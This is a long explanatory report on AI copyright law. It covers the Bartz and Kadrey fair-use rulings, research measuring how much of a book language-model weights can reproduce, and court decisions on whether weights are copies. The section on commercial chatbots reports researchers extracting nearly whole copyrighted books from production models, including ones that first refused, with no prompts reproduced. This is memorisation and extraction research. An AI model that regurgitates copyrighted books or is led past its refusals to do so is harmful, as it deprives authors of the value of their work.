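Alsup had cited *Napster* and *Gonzalez* against Anthropic, but Chhabria mentioned neither case. He wrote that this sort of file-sharing infringes copyright "in the vast majority of cases". He noted that a court had found LibGen liable and that prosecutors had charged the founders of Z-Library, another shadow library. He also quoted a 2013 Ninth Circuit decision for the rule, applied in *Napster*, that uploading and downloading violate separate rights.

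This rule identifies the right at stake but doesn't settle whether fair use excuses the copying. The users in *Napster* and *Gonzalez* downloaded songs to listen to them, so their ultimate purpose was the ordinary one for music. Under Chhabria's reasoning they would still lose, but Meta could win despite copying from a similar source.

Judge Chhabria rejected Meta's claim that its use of shadow libraries was irrelevant to fair use. If Meta's visits had earned the libraries advertising revenue, or its torrenting had helped other people get books without paying, that would have weighed against fair use. The plaintiffs offered no evidence of either. At the hearing, their lawyer suggested that Meta's example would reduce the stigma of using shadow libraries but conceded that nothing in the record showed this happening.

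One of Meta's experts had testified that the company probably contributed computing resources to the BitTorrent network if its software had certain settings, but nobody had established what the settings were. Chhabria also saw no sign that such a contribution would have helped the shadow libraries, and he cited a 2010 article that put books at less than 1 per cent of torrented material. Another plaintiff with better evidence could get a different result.

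### The two orders compared

Wolters Kluwer's *Does Using In-Copyright Works as Training Data Infringe?* identifies pirated books and market dilution as the judges' main points of disagreement. The judges agreed on more than their tone suggests, including that bad faith should not decide the matter.

| Issue | Alsup in *Bartz* | Chhabria in *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of training | Transformative, like a reader learning to write | Transformative, but unlike human reading |
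| Use of authors' expression | Accepted, but the model gave the public none of it | Accepted, so *Sega* and *Connectix* do not apply |
| Whole books copied | Reasonable for training | Reasonable for training |
| Text repeated to users | None alleged | At most 50 tokens in tests |
| Lost licence fees | Do not count | Do not count |
| Competing AI-written books | Do not count | Count, and may decide the case |
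| Pirated source copies | A separate use when kept as a library, and not fair | Fair, because their purpose was training |
| Lost sale of a copy | Counts against the pirated library | Too small to outweigh the purpose |

Alsup assumed that Claude would lead to an explosion of competing books and still ruled for Anthropic on training. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not proved that its model would have this effect. An author with good evidence that competing books would dilute the market might therefore lose before Alsup but win before Chhabria, even if the developer had bought every book.

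### The limits of Meta's victory

The ruling binds only the thirteen authors. They had sued on behalf of a wider class, but Meta proposed that Chhabria rule on their individual claims before deciding whether to certify one. This spared Meta the expense of fighting over a class, but every other author whose book Meta had used remained free to sue.

Chhabria expected authors with better evidence to win often. But he said a non-profit developer training a model for medical research or national security might still win despite some market dilution. A developer might also win if the authors' books faced little competition from AI. He called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against developers would stop the technology, because companies that expected to earn billions or trillions of dollars could pay for licences.

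This prediction is consistent with his refusal to count lost licence fees. An author cannot use those fees to prove that a use is unfair, but once the author has proved it on other grounds, a licence is the usual way to make the use lawful. Licensing would not stop the flood of books, because a model trained on licensed novels can write just as many. Authors would be paid for the harm, though those whose books a developer did not want would presumably receive nothing.

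News organisations, publishers and other authors have since taken up the theory in consolidated lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. Outside groups had filed 56 briefs there by November 2026, and Kang reports that at least 44 of them discussed dilution. Unions from the creative industries quoted an early OpenAI employee's prediction that better models would make genre novelists more worried about "us substituting for them on Amazon". The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had no comparable statement about Llama.

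## How much of a book a model's weights can reproduce, measured from 2021 to 2026

Judge Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models held compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books, and Judge Chhabria relied on tests in which Llama repeated no more than 50 tokens of any plaintiff's book. Researchers have measured memorisation across many more books and models than either case involved. Most models can reproduce very little of most books, but a few can reproduce nearly all of some famous ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download, can regenerate the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word.

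A model's weights hold statistical relationships learned from the training text, and for some works these are strong enough for the model to generate the work again, as Lemley and Cooper explain in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026). The model does not store a book as a file that somebody could open. Researchers usually look for memorised text by extraction, which means prompting the model and checking whether its output matches its training data.

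### Early tests

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues ran the first extraction study of a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-2, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020, published at a conference in 2021). They identified only about 600 memorised examples from 40 gigabytes of training text. This was a minimum, because they searched the model's output by hand.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, used the training text itself as the prompt. They took passages from the Pile, a public collection on which the GPT-Neo models had trained, gave each model the start of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data. Three things made extraction more likely:

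- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages extracted by 19 percentage points.
- **Repetition.** The more often a passage appeared in the training data, the more likely the model was to reproduce it. Models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times, but it did happen.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model completed 33 per cent of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65 per cent after a 450-token one.

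These percentages come from a sample that deliberately included extra repeated text, so they are much higher than the rate for ordinary training data. GPT-2, which had trained on different text, served as a check on whether larger models were simply better at guessing. It completed about 6 per cent of the same passages, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reported that extraction also worked on commercial systems, yielding more than 10,000 memorised examples from ChatGPT for $200. But none of these studies measured how much of a particular book a model had memorised, which an author needs to know when she sues over her own book.

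### Calculating the chance of a passage

The early tests mostly showed only whether a model reproduced a passage, because they checked just its single most likely continuation. In ordinary use, software picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a memorised passage one time and different text the next. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculated how often a model would produce a given passage.

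Suppose a model has received 50 tokens of a novel as its prompt. Let q₁ be the probability that it gives to the correct next token, q₂ the probability of the correct token after that, and so on. The probability that it produces the next 50 tokens exactly is

P = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₅₀.

Because P is the product of 50 token probabilities, small differences in those probabilities change it greatly. If every token has a probability of 0.99, P is 0.99⁵⁰, so the model produces the passage about 60 per cent of the time. At 0.9 per token, it produces the passage about once in 194 attempts. At 0.5, which would still be a good guess at the next word of a novel, the chance is about one in a quadrillion. A model that has not memorised a passage will therefore almost never produce 50 tokens of it exactly.

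The researchers could calculate these probabilities without generating thousands of outputs because they had both the books and the weights. They ran the real text through the model once and read off the probability of each correct token. The calculation assumed a common setting in which the software chooses among the 40 most likely tokens at each step.

They applied this test along the whole length of a book. They took the first 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt and the other 50 as the target, then moved forward 10 characters and repeated the test. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 passages. They overlapped the passages because outsiders do not know how a developer divided a book for training.

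A passage counted as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1 per cent chance of producing it. The researchers then worked out what share of a book's characters fell within at least one extracted passage, and repeated this with stricter thresholds.

### Two hundred books and fourteen models

Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection that Anthropic and Meta had used. They picked 100 at random and chose the other 100 to include works by the *Kadrey* plaintiffs as well as popular and obscure titles. They ran the test on 14 models with published weights, from Meta, Google, Alibaba and other developers.

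*Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* had one of the most extreme results. The table compares it with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the case against Meta. Llama 1 65B is an older Meta model nearly the same size as Llama 3.1 70B. The second column shows the average per-token probability a passage needs to meet each threshold.

| Chance of producing the passage | Average needed per token | *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter*, Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B |
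|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 98.6% | 43.26% of the book | 4.40% | 0.12% |
| At least 10% | 95.5% | 75.44% | 15.00% | 0.28% |
| At least 1% | 91.2% | 90.89% | 25.48% | 0.38% |

At the lowest threshold, which counts passages that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce at least 0.1 per cent of the time, the passages covered about 96.3 per cent of *Harry Potter*. News reports in 2025 quoted 42 per cent, a figure from an earlier version of the study that counted passages the model would reproduce at least half the time. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor and co-author, told Understanding AI (*Meta’s Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter*, 2025) that the team had expected "one or two percent". Lemley had previously represented Meta in *Kadrey* and Anthropic in *Bartz*.

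The 43 per cent figure is the share of the novel's text that lies in short passages the model will usually reproduce correctly when given the 50 tokens before them. It does not mean that a user could ask for the novel and receive 43 per cent of it. Someone copying a book this way would need to have about half of it already.

Most of the 200 books were much closer to *Sandman Slim*. At the 0.1 per cent threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised less than 2 per cent of most of them, but more than 10 per cent of many others. It had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly chosen books. DeepSeek and Alibaba models of similar size had memorised only about 4 and 6 per cent of *The Alchemist*.

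Averages hide this variation. Testing only random passages from Books3 would have shown that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 per cent of them, a figure that fairly describes the whole collection but is badly misleading about *1984*.

Most of the *Kadrey* plaintiffs' books showed little memorisation, but Llama 3.1 70B could correctly continue much of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* in 50-token pieces. This is consistent with the expert tests in *Kadrey*, since a model can complete many separate 50-token pieces without ever producing a longer run.

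#### Checking for false positives

The researchers first tested whether a good model could produce these passages without having seen the book. They used Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books. From Coates's book, it reproduced only quotations that are common online, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech.

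The study then tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. The models reproduced copyright notices and popular quotations, but not the books' original prose. In one novel with about 62,000 test passages, the most likely passage of original text had roughly a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated. The threshold for counting a passage as extracted was 13 orders of magnitude higher, so the study is much more likely to have missed memorised text than to have counted lucky guesses as memorised.

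#### Regenerating a whole book

Since Llama 3.1 70B could continue almost any part of *Harry Potter*, the researchers tried to recover the novel in one run. They gave the model the first few words and searched for the most probable continuation, feeding the model's output back to it as the prompt. The only other text they supplied from the book was chapter headings, which they inserted when the model would otherwise have stopped.

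The result was a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. Its similarity to the original was 0.992, where 1 means identical. Most differences were in formatting or spelling, such as "Mom" for "Mum", although the model occasionally skipped a line. The procedure involves no random choices, so running it again gives the same text. The researchers describe this as an extreme case, and it does not show that people could recover most other books.

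Cooper has co-authored most of the recent research on memorised books, so results from other groups are useful. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues used the closely related Llama 3 70B to reconstruct *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens, with very high similarity to the original.

### Why models memorise some books and not others

The most likely explanation is repetition, since a popular book can appear in training data many times, as whole copies, excerpts and quotations on websites. Ma and colleagues found that extraction rates rose with a book's popularity. Similarly, Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models, from several companies, had all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations that are widespread online.

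This evidence is indirect, because outsiders cannot count how often each book appeared in Meta's training data. Meta's newer models also memorised more of particular books than its older models of similar size, although all had trained on Books3. Repetition on the internet cannot explain that difference, so choices made during training must matter as well.

Developers try to remove duplicates from training data, but *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that near-duplicates survive even aggressive filtering. It also reports that developers have run short of new high-quality text and now train on the same data more than once. Near-duplicates and repeated training both give a model more chances to memorise a book.

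#### How much text the weights could hold

A model's size limits how much it can memorise in total. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated this limit by training small models on random tokens. Random tokens have no grammar or other patterns, so a model can improve its predictions only by memorising them.

The information in random text is also easy to calculate. The researchers drew each token from 2,048 possibilities, so each token held 11 bits (2¹¹ = 2,048) and a sequence of 64 tokens held 704. As they added more sequences, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

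If the same rate applied to a model with 70 billion parameters, its capacity would be

70 billion × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits, or about 31.5 gigabytes.

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Dividing the capacity by the amount of training text gives

252 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.017 bits per token.

Storing text exactly takes far more than this, even for a model that already predicts English well. If the model's general training on the language gives the correct next token a probability q, storing that token takes a further −log₂ q bits. Suppose q is typically one in eight, so that each token takes 3 bits. If the model used its weights for nothing else, it could then hold about 84 billion tokens verbatim, less than 0.6 per cent of its training text.

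*Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is a little over 100,000 tokens long, so at 3 bits per token it needs about 38 kilobytes, or less than one part in 800,000 of the estimated capacity. Even the 196,640 books in Books3 would need only about 7 gigabytes if they were all that length. Although the limit prevents a model from memorising everything it trains on, it leaves enough capacity for a particular book, or even a large library.

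The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying it to a model with 70 billion is an extrapolation. Other methods give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and an experiment with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8. The choice of estimate makes little difference here, because even 4 bits per parameter would provide less than 0.02 bits per training token.

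Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text after carefully removing duplicates. The models memorised individual passages until they approached their capacity, then relied more on patterns that many passages share. With enough training text, they completed passages they had trained on no more often than passages they had never seen. This fits the low average for Books3. The experiment excluded the repetition that probably leads models to memorise famous books, so it does not contradict the results for *Harry Potter*.

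### Extraction from commercial chatbots

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against repeating copyrighted text, so results from downloadable models may not apply to them. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright, supplying only a short excerpt from the start of each book. They counted only nearly verbatim passages with at least 100 matching words.

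The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost is what the developer charged for the main part of the run.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest nearly verbatim passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
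| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok began reproducing the book when the researchers asked, while Claude and GPT-4.1 initially refused. Each row shows a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank the companies by risk. Every run except GPT-4.1's recovered far more than the 16 per cent obtained from snippets in the Google Books case.

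*Harry Potter* was again unusual, since most runs recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. Claude also reproduced more than 94 per cent of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, the last two of which are out of copyright in the United States. The researchers could not get any of the models to begin reproducing a novel published on 31 July 2025, too late for any of them to have trained on it.

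All four models date from 2025, and Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface by the end of November. The results may not hold for later models, which have different training data and safeguards. But the results show that a company's model can contain a book in its weights while ordinary users see no sign of it.

### What a match proves

A long exact match is strong evidence that a model memorised the text, but researchers disagree about how far to rely on extraction. Morris and colleagues argue that extraction does not prove memorisation, because a suitable prompt can make a model output almost anything. A model may also produce text by working it out, as when it answers a sum it did not see in training.

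Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, reply that researchers can account for ordinary prediction by running the same test on similar text that the model cannot have seen. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public, on Wikipedia. When the target was 10 tokens long, the model completed 7.54 per cent of passages from its training data. The test's false-positive rate, based on newer Wikipedia entries, was 1.84 per cent, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could have been ordinary prediction. With 50-token targets, the completion rate was 0.74 per cent and the false-positive rate was 0.04 per cent.

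This is a good answer to Morris and colleagues where suitable comparison text exists. It also shows why length matters, since a match of a few words may be a common phrase, but memorisation is the only plausible explanation for a match of several hundred words.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that three commercial models, after extra training on novels, reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of another book's words when prompted with summaries of its plot. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the study counted matches as short as five words and pooled them from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The summaries also contained names and phrases from the books, which a model could rearrange into a short match. The study did not test books published after the models were trained, so the number of false matches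 is unknown.

Cooper accepts that the longest passages, up to about 460 consecutive words, are real extractions. The study is therefore good evidence that these models memorised parts of some books, but not that they memorised 90 per cent of any book.

### What a failed attempt leaves open

Failing to extract a passage does not show that the weights lack it, because the prompt may be too short. Passages extracted from Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5 per cent of *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. A refusal is even less informative. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, which does not show whether its weights contain the second.

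A test that requires every token to match can also miss text that a model reproduces almost exactly. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report that an early Llama model had a 14 per cent chance of producing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but at least a 36 per cent chance of producing either that passage or one of two nearly identical versions. They could extract 1.42 per cent of the Wikipedia passages they tested from OLMo 2 32B when they required an exact match, and 2.57 per cent when they allowed small differences.

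A model can memorise text yet be so unlikely to output it that no user would ever see it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B for such memorisation of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a newer book by the same author for comparison. The model gave every original passage in the newer book a probability of no more than about 10⁻²¹. It gave higher probabilities to passages covering 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, which the researchers take as evidence of memorisation. This figure depends on a single comparison book, but passages covering 55.6 per cent of the novel still exceeded a threshold 100,000 times higher.

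Only 12.3 per cent of the novel was in passages that a user could expect to obtain word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

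## Whether weights are copies in law, 2023 to 2026

Courts have to decide whether a file of model weights is a copy of a book when the model has memorised text from it. Llama 3.1 70B can regenerate nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from its opening words, but it has also memorised passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that it would not be expected to produce within the age of the universe. If weights are copies, a developer who trains a model makes an infringing copy, as does anyone who downloads it, unless they have a defence. Judges in London and Munich reached opposite results a week apart in November 2025, and American courts had not decided the question by mid-2026, according to Lemley and Cooper.

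### The argument that weights can be copies

The US definition of a copy covers any object from which people can perceive or reproduce a work "with the aid of a machine or device". *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) reads this as a functional test, under which an object is a copy if someone can get enough of the work back out of it, however the object stores the work. In their example, the owner of a Blu-ray disc of *Barbie* copies the film to a computer drive at a lower resolution and in another format. The drive is still a copy of *Barbie* because software can play the film from it, and the same drive can also be a copy of *Oppenheimer*.

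"The Files Are in the Computer" defines a model as having memorised a work when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that work can be reconstructed from the model. The paper argues that such a model has been a copy in the legal sense since training. When the model later outputs that text, it makes another copy.

The main evidence that weights contain copies is that models can reproduce training material that is not in the prompt. In 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and showed that GPT-4, given the start of an article, would continue with hundreds of words of it almost exactly. In another test, researchers gave Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, only the name "Ann Graham Lotz". It returned a grainy version of one particular photograph from its training data, although many different portraits of her would have fit the prompt.

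OpenAI replied to the newspaper that such results came from manipulated prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the lawsuit by saying that someone who measured a toothpick precisely enough and converted the digits into letters could "find" that day's *New York Times* in it. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that the person measuring would have to supply the whole article. They compare the toothpick to a program that prints whatever the user types, which can output any novel without containing one.

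The difference is measurable in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose a model that has never seen a passage gives each correct token a probability of one in eight. Someone steering it through 50 tokens would have to supply about

50 × log₂ 8 = 150 bits.

If the model has memorised the passage and gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, the figure falls to

50 × log₂ (1 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.7 bits.

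Almost all the information then comes from the weights. With the toothpick, all of it comes from the person holding the ruler.

### The argument that they are not

Training adjusts the same weights in response to millions of works, and nobody can point to the weights that hold the first chapter of a particular novel, though an engineer could easily find that chapter in an e-book file. Lemley and Cooper, who think models store memorised text, concede that even the people who build models typically don't know what a model has retained or where.

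Attempts to extract most books from a model also fail. When the two researchers' team tried a procedure like the one that had recovered *Harry Potter* on *Sandman Slim*, Llama correctly named the hero, whose name was not in the prompt, but then wrote a different story. It had learned something about the book, but copyright does not protect facts about a book.

The statute also requires the work to be "fixed" in the object. A typewriter can produce any novel, but nobody calls it a copy of one. If a model assembles a passage only in response to a prompt, the passage is first fixed in the output, and only the output infringes. On this view the model resembles the Betamax, a general-purpose machine that some owners misuse. A weakness of this comparison is that a new Betamax contained no programmes, whereas Llama, as released, can easily produce *Harry Potter* but not most other novels.

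A more technical objection is that the same prompt can yield a memorised passage on one run and something else on the next, while a work counts as fixed only if its embodiment is "sufficiently permanent or stable" for people to perceive or reproduce it. Lemley and Cooper note that American courts have not had to decide whether a work is fixed if it appears only some of the time. But the weights do not change between runs. The variation comes from the software that picks tokens, which a user can set to choose the most probable token every time. The objection is therefore weak for *Harry Potter*, which Llama reproduces identically whenever the researchers repeat their procedure. It is stronger for a passage that appears once in several thousand attempts.

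In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue, by Lemley and Cooper's account, that the result of extraction depends too much on the prompt and on what the tester already knows. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where the signals carry information about what the person saw but a separate system has to turn them into an image. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate system, because the model under test generates the words itself. They seem right about where the words come from, but this doesn't settle the legal question, because a judge could accept that the weights contain information about a novel and still doubt that the novel is fixed in them.

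The wording of the Copyright Act will not resolve that doubt. Section 101 defines a work as fixed when somebody embodies it in a copy "by or under the authority of the author". Under a literal reading, a pirated disc would not be a copy, because the work's author never authorised it. Lemley and Cooper, who observe that courts have always ignored this problem, expect judges to fall back on the purpose of the law.

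### Compressed files and human memory

People can't read an MP3's raw data, and the format permanently discards some of the sound, but Napster's users still infringed by copying MP3s. Neither an unreadable format nor some loss of detail is therefore enough to keep a file of model weights from counting as a copy.

In 2022 Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, said the company had compressed two billion images, totaling 100,000 gigabytes, into a file of two to four gigabytes. Artists suing the company later quoted him. But his figures leave only one or two bytes per image, so the model cannot hold a separate compressed copy of every image. Two bytes can take only 65,536 different values, too few to give each of two billion images its own number.

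A model could still store some of the images despite that average, because it need not divide its capacity equally among them. The writer Ted Chiang described ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG, or compressed image, of the web. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept the description but add that some parts of the picture are sharp. The comparison therefore works well for *Harry Potter* but badly for *Sandman Slim*.

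Developers have a stronger argument when they compare a model to human memory. An actor who has learned a play by heart is not a copy of it, and she infringes copyright only if she writes it down or performs it in public without permission. If a model "memorises" in the same way, its weights should not infringe either until somebody prompts it.

There are good reasons to treat the actor differently, however. If human memories counted as copies, people would infringe copyright by remembering what they read. Nobody can duplicate the actor's memory or put it online, whereas anyone with access to a file of weights can copy it exactly. Lemley and Cooper also warn that "memorisation" does not mean that a model studies as a person would for an exam. The comparison with people may bear on whether training is fair use, as Judge Alsup thought, but it is a poor guide to what a computer file contains.

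### Copies of some works and not others

These examples lead to a middle view, in which Llama 3.1 70B is a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*, just as a drive may hold one film and not another. The U.S. Copyright Office took this position in its May 2025 report. It said the answer depends on whether training leaves "substantial protectable expression" from the work in the weights (quoted by the law firm Cline Williams, 2025). The content "need not be directly perceivable to constitute a copy" (quoted in Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*). The Office added that people who copy such weights could infringe even if they had no part in the training (reported by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025, a blog that tracks AI lawsuits). The Office's reports do not bind judges, and Lemley and Cooper remark that it cited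 no case for treating whatever the weights contain as a fixed copy.

This view still needs a rule for how easy it must be to extract the text. Cooper and Grimmelmann count a work as memorised if anyone could reconstruct it from the model by any means. Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will instead find a copy only if the work is easy to extract. They call this outcome unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law.

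Both tests have awkward results. Under the stricter one, a model could be a copy of a passage that no user will ever see. Under the easy-extraction test, a model might become a copy when somebody publishes a better way to prompt it, even though its weights have not changed. A company deciding whether to download the model could not be sure of its legal position. The easy-extraction test still fits the statute better, because the definition of a copy depends on people being able to perceive or reproduce the work.

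Courts would also have to decide how much memorised text is enough to infringe. Researchers often test for 50 tokens, which is convenient for measuring memorisation but has no legal significance. Cooper and Grimmelmann mention one court that found that the words "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug infringed the film's copyright, and another that refused to protect the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant". A model that could complete many separate sentences from a novel would be a harder case than one that could reproduce a chapter.

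### The American rulings

Judge Chhabria rejected a much broader theory in the Meta case in November 2023, when only the first LLaMA models were at issue. The authors claimed that the models themselves were infringing derivative works, meaning unauthorised adaptations of their books. "This is nonsensical," he wrote, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta, 2023* (2026). Their theory would have made a model an adaptation of every book it trained on, even if no trace of the book remained in it. The authors had not alleged that any output resembled their books, so he had no reason to consider whether someone could recover the text. The dismissal therefore offers little guidance on models that can reproduce a book's text.

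In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a group of artists argued that Stable Diffusion contained compressed copies of its training images. Judge William Orrick, of the same California court, dismissed this claim in 2023. Fenwick's *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* explains that the artists had not made clear whether they meant actual copies, such as compressed JPEG files, or algorithms that could reconstruct the images. They amended their complaint, relying partly on Mostaque's remark, and Orrick let the copyright claims proceed on 12 August 2024.

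The artists now had two theories, according to The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*. Under the "model theory", the trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 was itself an infringing copy or derivative work. Under the "distribution theory", anyone distributing the model distributed the artists' works. Runway, another AI company whose product incorporated Stable Diffusion, asked Orrick to dismiss both, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024). He refused. Bloomberg Law's *Artists Advance ‘Compressed Copies’ Theory in Stability AI Suit* (2024) reports that he thought the artists had done enough, at that early stage, to support their claim that the model stored their work as mathematical representations.

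On a motion to dismiss, a judge decides only whether the plaintiffs could win if their allegations were true, so Orrick did not find that Stable Diffusion held any artist's picture. But if storing a work in mathematical form could never make a copy, the claim should have failed at that stage. The ruling therefore helps plaintiffs on the law. The Copyright Office relied on it for that reason and contrasted it with Chhabria's dismissal.

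### Why London and Munich disagreed

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the same image generator. By the trial it accepted that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom, and it abandoned its claims about training and outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. That left a claim of "secondary infringement", which in British law means importing, possessing or dealing in an infringing copy while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is one. This differs from American secondary liability, which concerns infringement by somebody else.

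Getty relied on section 27(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, under which an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that training Stable Diffusion in the UK would have involved copying its photographs, so the weights were an infringing copy whatever they contained. The law firm William Fry notes that Getty did not argue that the weights stored the photographs.

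Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled against Getty on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an "article" could be intangible, so weights could qualify in principle. But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and found on the evidence that the weights had never contained or stored Getty's works (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Getty's reading has some support in the words of section 27(3), which concern how an article was made. But it could also lead to strange results. For example, a reference book that reproduced nobody's prose might be an infringing copy if its author had photocopied novels while researching it.

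A week later the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers. GEMA had shown that ChatGPT would print lyrics from GEMA's repertoire. The court held that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics both in the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o and in ChatGPT's answers, according to Hogan Lovells and to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*.

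OpenAI's models held the lyrics only as probability values spread over many parameters. According to the law firm CMS, the court considered this irrelevant because a prompt could make the models reproduce the lyrics in recognisable form. An article on Mondaq reports that the models often assigned probabilities close to 100 per cent to the tokens in the memorised lyrics. A model that had learned only the general patterns of German pop lyrics would not assign such high probabilities to each word.

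OpenAI also relied on an EU exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access for automated analysis. The court agreed that the exception covered copies made while assembling training data, but held that it did not cover lyrics that remained in the finished model, because keeping them there served no further analysis. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and largely upheld GEMA's claims for information and damages.

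| | *Getty v. Stability AI*, London | *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Photographs | Song lyrics |
| Claimant's case about the weights | Making them in the UK would have infringed, even if they stored nothing | They contained the lyrics |
| Legal test | Whether an imported article was an "infringing copy" | Whether OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics in any form |
| Court's view of storage | The weights never contained the photographs | Recoverable text counts, even as probabilities |
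| Result on the weights | Not an infringing copy | Unlawful reproduction |

The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. The Munich court applied EU law, where the reproduction right covers copying "by any means and in any form", in whole or in part. Getty could not use the ordinary reproduction right against training done abroad, so it had to rely on a provision about imports.

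The facts explain more of the difference between the two rulings. GEMA could show lyrics that OpenAI's models had produced, while Getty did not claim that its photographs could be recovered from Stable Diffusion's weights. A court that followed the middle view could treat OpenAI's models as copies of a few songs without treating Stable Diffusion as a copy of any Getty photograph.

Smith's finding should therefore not be read as a general rule that image models store nothing. Google DeepMind researchers had extracted the Lotz portrait and other training images from a version of Stable Diffusion in 2023. But the two courts did reason differently, since Smith asked what the weights held and the Munich judges looked at what came out of them. If Getty had shown that a prompt could recover one of its photographs, a British court would have had to decide whether weights store a photograph when they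 hold probabilities from which it can be recovered.

Higher courts may change both results. Lemley and Cooper describe the Munich ruling as under appeal, and Hogan Lovells listed an appeal in the Getty case as pending in May 2026.

### The first generative AI case at the EU's highest court

The German law firm Härting was surprised that the Munich judges had not referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which gives binding interpretations of EU law. A Budapest court had already sent the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training, in a dispute between Google and Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news sites. Like Company claimed that Google had used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot, and that the chatbot had reproduced the articles for users.

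On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's advocates general, advised it not to answer those two questions. An advocate general gives an opinion before the judges decide, and they are free to reject it. The CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release in Spanish, gives two reasons for his advice. There was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and the special right for press publishers that Like Company relied on covers only "online use", which does not include training.

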